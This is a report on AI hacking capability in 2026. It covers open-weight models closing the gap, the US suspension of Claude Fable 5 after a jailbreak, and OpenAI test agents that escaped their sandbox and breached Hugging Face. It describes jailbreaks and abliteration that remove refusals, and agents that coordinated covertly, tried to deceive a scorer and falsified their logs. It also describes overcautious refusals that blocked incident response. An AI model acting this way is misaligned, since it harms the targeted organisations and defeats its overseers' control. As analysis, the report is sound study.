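The British institute and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3 on the same network as the closed models, so the results can be compared (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

| Model | Released | Weights | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
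|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Closed | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Closed | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Open | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Open | 17 |

Kimi K3 averaged one step more than Opus 4.6, so the first closed model in the table to match it is Mythos Preview. That makes the lag just over three months. If Kimi K3 had averaged one step fewer, Opus 4.6 would have matched it, and the lag would have been more than five months. A difference as small as one step can therefore change a lag based on a single test by two months.

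### Why the estimates differ

Open models are further behind in some subjects than in others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test in which models interpret photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, compared with four months on the general index. AISI warned readers not to draw conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results, so they don't show how soon open models will match closed ones in subjects such as biology.

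The newest estimate for hacking is a lag of six to seven months, at the upper end of AISI's range. It comes from *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, October 2026), which ranked GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, as the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests. In June, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, had suggested a lag of five to seven months, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026). Another study, which rated hacking tasks by how long they take human professionals, estimated that the older GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind, as 4o4-ai reports.

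The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. One likely reason is that developers can train their models on public questions or similar ones. But private tests may exaggerate the gap. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, where the models may perform worse. AISI did not use the developers' own servers either, and it made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

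Comparisons over several years have a further problem. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes every benchmark as the product of a particular era. Once a test is too easy, open and closed models both score close to the maximum and the gap seems to vanish. On a new and difficult test, the older models all score near zero, so their ranking is mostly chance.

### When a model like Mythos became public

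Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model of similar hacking ability would appear between 7 August and 7 November. This assumes that open models can repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump, and AISI said its results did not predict whether they would.

Without such a jump, open models would take longer to catch up. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. Open models that stayed 4 to 7 months behind the trend would therefore have matched it after 11 to 14 months, between March and June 2027. Epoch AI's estimate has an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months, which widens the window to between November 2026 and December 2027.

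Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, a week into the earlier of these two periods. The company had trained it in controlled environments to find security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, with a score of 84.5%. Z.ai gave selected security partners access first and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards.

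Anthropic wrote on 29 September that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived" (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. In a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 gained full control of the target program in four, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none.

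Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and in September 2026 it accused Z.ai and six other Chinese developers of distilling Claude, so it has reasons to stress the danger of Z.ai's model. But the ExploitBench result is more credible because Anthropic gains little by telling customers that a free model is almost as good as its own at a difficult task.

Lee and Barry's lag of 6 to 7 months instead places GLM-5.3, released in August, at the level closed models had reached in January or February, before Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's hacking index covers about fifteen tests, so it is a better guide to overall ability than ExploitBench alone. An open model matched Mythos Preview at writing Chrome exploits in less than five months, near the short end of AISI's range, but apparently had not matched it across a wider range of hacking tests by mid-October.

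The security company Irregular also found GLM-5.3 impressive but limited. The model completed three of 13 attack scenarios in simulated networks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026)). Irregular had seen closed models make similar progress, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

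Irregular also planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed code from memory, which could have helped it notice the changes. Chrome's engine is open source too, so memory may also have raised scores on ExploitBench. But Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so memory would not necessarily favour GLM-5.3 over Mythos Preview.

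The Israeli company A Security avoided the problem by creating new web applications for its test, published on 23 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in each run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, matching or beating five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. Each set of applications contained 14 flaws, so the two models differed by one flaw per set. The test included no Anthropic model, so we can't tell from it whether either Chinese model had caught up with Mythos Preview.

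Some people argue that much of what Mythos Preview could do was already public. AISLE, the start-up that had tried existing small open-weight models on Anthropic's showcased flaws, claimed in June that its own agents were outperforming Mythos in several tests. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) adds that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without such models. According to the headline of SecureWorld's *Alert*, GLM-5.2 matches Mythos at finding bugs.

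These claims are more convincing for finding flaws than for exploiting them. In the joint British and American test, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, which was lower than Kimi K3's score and less than a third of the best American models' average. The ability to find many of these flaws was probably public before Mythos Preview, but the ability to turn them into complete attacks came later.

### Why the same ability gets cheaper

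The cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls over time, even as the cost of building the best model rises, partly because algorithms improve. If better algorithms keep halving the necessary computing power every eight months, a developer that starts four months after a rival needs about 30% less for the same result, and one that starts seven months after needs about 45% less. A late starter can also concentrate on the abilities it most wants to match, as Z.ai did with hacking, and train its model on the first model's answers.

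These savings partly compensate for weaker hardware. Pukar Hamal, chief executive of SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the most advanced chips and the data needed to compete at the frontier. A chip shortage is a bigger obstacle to being first than to matching an existing model.

Using the finished model has become cheaper too. AISI compared the costs of paired closed and open-weight models on tasks that both always solved, using the developers' advertised prices. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents, about one forty-fifth of the $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An attacker can therefore fail many times with DeepSeek V4 Pro and still spend less than on one attempt with Opus 4.5.

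These prices are falling partly because newer chips do more work for the same money and many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Any company with enough hardware can also host an open-weight model, so competition keeps its price close to the cost of computing. Smaller models are improving too. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year.

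Low prices did not always lead to low bills in the A Security test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, but GLM-5.3 cost $10.49, slightly more than the cheapest closed model. These figures exclude much of the surrounding work, including the initial search for suspicious places in the code.

### What a downloader still needs

The strongest open-weight models are too large for an ordinary computer. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model with 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 700 gigabytes and would fill nine data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Compressing each parameter to 4 bits, as llama.cpp did with LLaMA, would halve the size of the weights. Even the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters (*GLM-5.3 Makes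 Cybersecurity Gains*) and would need 160 gigabytes after the same compression.

Someone without this hardware can rent it or pay a company that already hosts the model. A hosting company can monitor requests and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can, so a careful criminal would rather rent the hardware and run the model privately. That costs more and takes some technical skill, but an organised gang could do it.

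The user also needs software that lets the model run commands, keep notes and recover from mistakes. A Security's system, for example, used four agents. Expertise still helps. Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3 Flash public information about two known flaws, and it built a working Chrome exploit in eight hours. The work cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of human attention. A beginner might not have known which flaws to combine or noticed when the model went wrong.

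A real attacker also has to get into the network first, a step that AISI's simulations leave out. Professional criminals can buy that access from specialised brokers. The security researcher Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds most of these criminals back. He expects the main change to come from privately run agents that help with many stages of an attack at once, which could let one person manage a team of them.

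### Independence, scrutiny and defence

Open weights make users less dependent on the developer. AISI points out that an organisation that runs its own copy need not worry that the developer will later change or withdraw the model. This concern became more pressing in June 2026, when the US government blocked foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Anthropic suspended it worldwide. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) reports that the suspension made people question the reliability of American AI.

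Outsiders can also examine an open-weight model more thoroughly, and some of AISI's own safety research requires access to weights. Irregular tested the version of GLM-5.3 that Z.ai had officially released, so its findings apply to the files everyone else downloaded, whereas the provider of a hosted model may change it after a test. In one test, Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but GLM-5.3 repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. A company that knows this can test whether the model follows instructions before giving it access to important systems.

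Defenders can use these models too. The security company Graphistry called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for "frontier-like" security work, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Project Glasswing had reached only about 200 organisations by June, so most small teams had no access to Mythos.

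In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. American models refused to help Hugging Face respond, so it used GLM-5.2. Someone investigating an intrusion may have to show a model the attacker's code and ask what it does, and a safeguard can easily mistake this for a request to help with an attack. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. His company benefits from the popularity of the open-weight models it hosts, but the refusals were a real problem in an emergency.

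### Removable safeguards and no recall

Z.ai said it protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with a downloaded copy, and it was weak. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. GLM-5.3 did not refuse any requests in Irregular's attack scenarios.

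If an open-weight model refuses a request, users can edit its weights to make it refuse less. Anthropic's researchers did this to GLM-5.3 using "abliteration", which finds the pattern of activity that accompanies refusals inside the network and suppresses it. The altered model refused less and could still do most of its normal work. Many users won't need to edit the weights. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but usually complied after a few more attempts. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak.

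Z.ai can publish a version of GLM-5.3 that corrects such weaknesses, but anyone who prefers the old version can keep it. This makes the period before release especially important for a hacking model. Z.ai's two-week delay gave its partners some time to test the model, but few software maintainers could have repaired many flaws in that time.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses developers' risk management, called Delangue's argument overstated and said the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He said a hospital cannot change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. A commentator told SecureWorld that the problem is worse for equipment such as old security cameras and building controls, which owners often forget about and rarely update.

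A study of Firefox supports Papadatos's point about speed. Mozilla publishes the browser's source code, so attackers can see some security fixes before users receive the update that contains them. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 turn such fixes into exploits that needed only one click from the victim. It succeeded for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. The fixes showed where the flaws were, so the attacker did not have to discover them. Defenders could use the same model to write fixes faster, but users would still be unprotected until they received the update.

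Closed developers could give defenders much of the same help without publishing weights, by offering vetted organisations a model with fewer restrictions. In June, OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive for legitimate security work. But an organisation under attack can't wait for a provider to check its identity, so this would help only those already approved. Until providers offer such access widely, small organisations will have good reason to keep a capable open-weight model for emergencies.

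## Claude Fable 5: released, then suspended by the US government after three days

Unlike GLM-5.3, Claude Fable 5 is a hosted model that Anthropic can withdraw from everyone at once. In June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw it three days after release. The model returned on 1 July, but the government has not published the evidence behind its order.

### One model, two levels of safeguards

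On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the vetted organisations in Project Glasswing. Both products use the same underlying model and cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, but their safeguards differ. Fable 5 has classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for the Glasswing partners.

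This let Anthropic sell most of the model's abilities to everyone. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never switched to Opus 4.8, and in those sessions the model was effectively as good as Mythos 5. But anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have the hacking abilities that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to offer the public.

Anthropic therefore set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. If a classifier blocks even routine security work, an attacker who gets slightly past it reaches only routine help. Anthropic worried most about a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities at once. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one without success, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks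 altogether. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to detect in time, and kept all traffic for 30 days to help.

### The order of 12 June

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., they gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a source at Anthropic.

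Anthropic did not, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The developer Simon Willison, who was running a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m., just over four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

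### Why everyone lost access

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. It already blocked access from China, but even blocking every country except the United States would not have been enough to comply. A French engineer living in Chicago counted as a foreign person if she was on a temporary visa, but not if she had permanent residence.

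Business customers made this even harder. A bank's software may send Claude requests on behalf of thousands of employees, and Anthropic may see only the bank's account. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might have to control access through internal tools and autonomous agents as well as individual logins (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

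Only a short list of organisations could use Mythos 5, but the rule was impractical even for that model because those organisations employed foreigners. Anthropic's own foreign staff also lost access. When the Commerce Department allowed a partial return two weeks later, it exempted the foreign employees of approved organisations. Anthropic then had to check only who a user worked for, which it could do.

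Anthropic could limit what Fable 5 would help with, choose which organisations received Mythos 5, and turn both models off within hours, but it had no way ready to restrict access by nationality. That is understandable, since Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. While it studied Amazon's report, Anthropic might have been able to send all programming requests to Opus 4.8 and keep Fable 5 available for other work. But officials wanted the model withdrawn and might have rejected this.

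### What Amazon found

According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Administration officials made the far more serious claim that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic's Fable 5* summarises press reports in which a White House official said that the National Security Agency had examined Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof".

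Anthropic judged the jailbreak to be minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, said that the technique had revealed a few simple, already known flaws. Anthropic did not mention the exploit code until *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June. By then it had tested other models on the same tasks. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

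Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report described, which she considered ordinary defensive work. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Their letter supported Anthropic's position but included no new test of the model.

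If Anthropic's comparison is right, attackers could still get the abilities shown in Amazon's report from other models after the suspension. But a comparison limited to those examples cannot rule out that the same technique would also have unlocked harder tasks that only Mythos 5 could do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability. Outsiders cannot check this without the full report and the government's evaluation, and Amazon has declined to discuss what it told officials.

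### What the government has not disclosed

Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain or use the models, according to Freifeld's Reuters report. He did not explain how Fable 5 would help them or why its safeguards were inadequate.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said that another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was responsible for such assessments. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

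Kessler and CAISI do not necessarily contradict each other, since strong safeguards might still be too weak for an exceptionally dangerous model. But CAISI's reported opinion makes the order's urgency harder to understand, unless the government knew something it has not revealed. CAISI's opinion is also known only through Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in sharing it.

### The terms of the return

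On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Fable 5 remained restricted. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios, which had seen the letter (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

A second letter, on 30 June, removed the licence requirement for both models. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, Lutnick recorded in the letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if "circumstances change". Spencer Fane points out that the letter does not define such circumstances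 or promise Anthropic notice, a hearing or an appeal.

Anthropic said it would give government testers early access to any new model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It said it would also tell officials about significant jailbreaks and share its reports on misuse with them before publishing them. It promised staff and computing power for joint research, and said it would work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

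Anthropic also worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that after Fable 5 returned, some users complained that it was worse at programming and refused basic biology questions. Anthropic eased the restrictions in its next models two months later. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the eased restrictions intervene 85% less often in medical and biology questions, and that some users could see about 60% fewer interventions over cybersecurity. Better classifiers could explain the change, but Anthropic may also have accepted more risk.

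Anthropic also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily others could get the technique. Officials and Anthropic could have used such a scale on 12 June to identify where they disagreed. But Anthropic proposed the scale during the dispute, and its first criterion matches Anthropic's main defence, that other models could do the same.

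### The case for stopping the release

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune (2026)). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details in the first call. According to The Executive Brief, Amodei asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw the model. Both accounts may therefore describe the same conversations, in which Amodei was willing to fix a problem but not to withdraw Fable 5 before seeing the evidence.

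Anthropic's own statements are the best public evidence for the government's case. The company says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. It made the same underlying model available to hundreds of millions of people, behind safeguards it expected someone would eventually bypass. If officials had waited for a proven universal jailbreak, attackers might have used it first. Anthropic could restore Fable 5 after a mistaken suspension, but nobody could undo a successful attack on a hospital or power company.

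A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment before the release. If so, officials missed the same problem that Anthropic did. They could reasonably change their minds when Amazon brought them new evidence, but that would not explain why they kept it secret after Anthropic had blocked the technique.

### The legal dispute over export controls

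Export controls usually apply to goods, software or technical knowledge sent abroad. US law also covers "deemed exports", in which a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a particular company that it needs a licence. Kessler said such letters do not require the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, and that other agencies had not conducted a review.

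It is unclear whether answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling it an export stretches the rules, because the user never receives the weights or source code, and BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its controls. The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, as Anthropic has warned. The essay answers that the rules on deemed exports exclude compiled software, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

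In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) found the government's legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Lutnick lifted it. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers. The announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026), does not mention access to models, so the rule does not appear to settle the question of legal authority.

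### The case against an unexplained order

Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a law with a transparent and fair process. It also argued that nearly every new model would fail the standard applied to Fable 5, because all of them have narrow jailbreaks. On 18 June, four members of the US House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evidence and his criteria for lifting the order. They also asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities.

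An executive order President Trump signed on 2 June set up voluntary government testing and ruled out mandatory licensing, but ten days later Anthropic needed a licence. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they avoided the voluntary route. Later that month, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request, but said this should not become the normal process. Companies may find it hard to refuse such a request after seeing a competitor lose its best model.

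The secrecy also allowed suspicion about the government's motives. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by putting the company on a national security blacklist. Tom's Hardware reported that Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the export controls. Publishing the technical findings, or letting an independent expert examine them, would have made his denial easier to believe.

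In a letter of 3 August 2026, five Democratic US senators accepted that the administration may have had real security concerns. But they argued that customers who cannot predict when Washington will withdraw an American model may choose a Chinese one. The senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly, asked officials how they distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger and how a company can challenge a decision. They requested an answer within 30 days.

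The senators gave limited evidence that customers would switch. They noted that the share price of a Chinese developer under US trade restrictions had roughly doubled after the suspension. This shows that investors expected the company to do well, but not that customers had moved to it. The senators did not name the developer, but if they meant Zhipu, its release of GLM-5.2 that month could explain part of the rise.

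The senators also mentioned Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model in July. Hugging Face used it because American models had refused its requests, not because of the suspension, since Fable 5 was available again by then. The example better supports the senators' other warning, that developers under government pressure may make their safeguards too strict. Anthropic's new classifier, which blocked more harmless work, also somewhat supports that concern.

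Customers had good reason to prepare for another suspension. Spencer Fane advised companies to have a substitute model ready and to cover government shutdowns in their contracts. The substitute did not have to be Chinese, and Anthropic directed users to Opus 4.8. But another American model would not reassure a foreign customer who feared that Washington might restrict it too. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some European lawmakers called the government's power a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis rejected the idea that the order deliberately targeted Europe. American customers had also lost access, but they could press their own government for an explanation.

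## Unreleased models that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026

The dispute over Claude Fable 5 concerned a publicly available model that Amazon's researchers had tested themselves. Outsiders can rarely test a model before its release, so they usually learn what it does from the developer or by finding it in their own systems. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all acknowledged in 2026 that their models had accessed other organisations' computers without permission during research or testing. In the largest known case, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own test until a week after the attack ended.

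### Why a model can cause harm before its release

A developer works with a new model for weeks or months before customers can use it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that a model at this stage may not have finished its safety training. Staff also switch off safeguards for some tests, because they can't measure how well a model attacks computers if it refuses to try. They need that measurement to decide how strong the safeguards on the public version should be.

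The developer relies instead on a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the model from reaching the internet or the company's other machines. But an agent needs tools, so engineers leave some openings, for example to let the agent fetch software. A model that is good at hacking may escape through one of them, especially if the developer runs thousands of copies at once.

Few people can notice an unreleased model's faults. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. Once a model is released, customers complain about its faults and outside researchers publish them.

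### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

The fullest accounts of the case are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August. METR is a non-profit that tests frontier models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning.

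OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to write an exploit for it. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from an internal store, and many shared the same login for it. The store ran on Artifactory, made by the software company JFrog.

The trouble began in training, well before the test. On 8 May an agent was working on a task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it required online files that the agent's sandbox blocked. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package store, failed, and left a file there. Four days later another agent left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as an unofficial message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw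 in the store to get onto the internet.

Around the same time, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarised the company's own account, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs.

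On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over the package store. The clearest warning came the next day, when a security tool raised an alert and staff traced it to ExploitGym. They saw that agents were using the store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. It continued for another week, until the agents' heavy traffic crashed the store on 4 July.

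On 5 July responders discovered that someone or something had gained administrator control of the store. They took it offline. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw and set up a clean copy with tighter rules. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not yet know about the message board or grasp its significance, although responders had identified it on 27 June. OpenAI approved a restart, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the clean copy went into service, agents reached a public website through it.

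The repair had removed the old messages and the known flaw. But OpenAI had trained its research model during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet, and the repair did not undo what the model had learned. Later on 8 July, agents running this model found a new way to leave messages in the store.

Several people at OpenAI had a chance to prevent the attack. The team that noticed the internet access in May could have warned more people, the on-call staff could have stopped the run in June, and whoever approved the restart in July could have waited. OpenAI has since promised to define who may pause a run and to build tools that can halt a particular test across the company. These promises suggest that in June it was unclear who could decide to pause a run, and that stopping one was harder than it should have been.

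### The attack and its discovery

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents used login credentials left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's software to take over part of the company's production systems and copy private data and code.

Hugging Face cut off the models' access on 13 July. Three days later it announced the attack and said that it had reported it to the police or other authorities, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to work out that an AI agent was responsible, because American models refused to help, but it did not know whose agent it was. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

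OpenAI found out about the attack on Hugging Face only because its agents had also attacked OpenAI. On 19 July, staff investigated an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems and traced it to ExploitGym. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and the companies realised they might be investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's package store in its own records, so it might eventually have identified OpenAI without help.

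When OpenAI made its role public on 21 July, it described one of the models involved as more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and not yet released, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In its August report, OpenAI called the model a research prototype that it had never intended to release.

OpenAI blocked the ExploitGym test on 20 July but took longer to shut down the research model. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work involving that model and closely related ones, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

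### What METR found about the agents

From 7 July, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 used the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to METR. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran the research model. The rest ran OpenAI's publicly sold model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters that would normally block hacking.

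Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to look for a way around the rules.

Within hours of setting up their main message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the secret code that each had to submit as proof of success. They could have submitted it for full marks, but they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the code. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but the agents spent days looking for ways to deceive it. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's report puts more weight on a simpler motive,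 finding the solutions.

Training had rewarded similar behaviour. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made the same behaviour more likely in future. Cheating still earns the reward if the scoring program doesn't detect it. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that agents had probed the systems around them increasingly often as training went on. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also proposed that training had rewarded such behaviour in an essay of 11 September, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*.

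METR's findings contradict Fortune's (2026) report in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. In the reasoning they wrote out before acting, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined it because they expected it to help the group find a way to cheat. Of 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% took part. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who had studied the attack and was quoted by Fortune, may still be right that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

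Some agents also falsified the record of their own actions. METR found small changes of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes appear to have been experiments, and whenever an agent explained its purpose, it was to deceive the automatic scorer, not a person.

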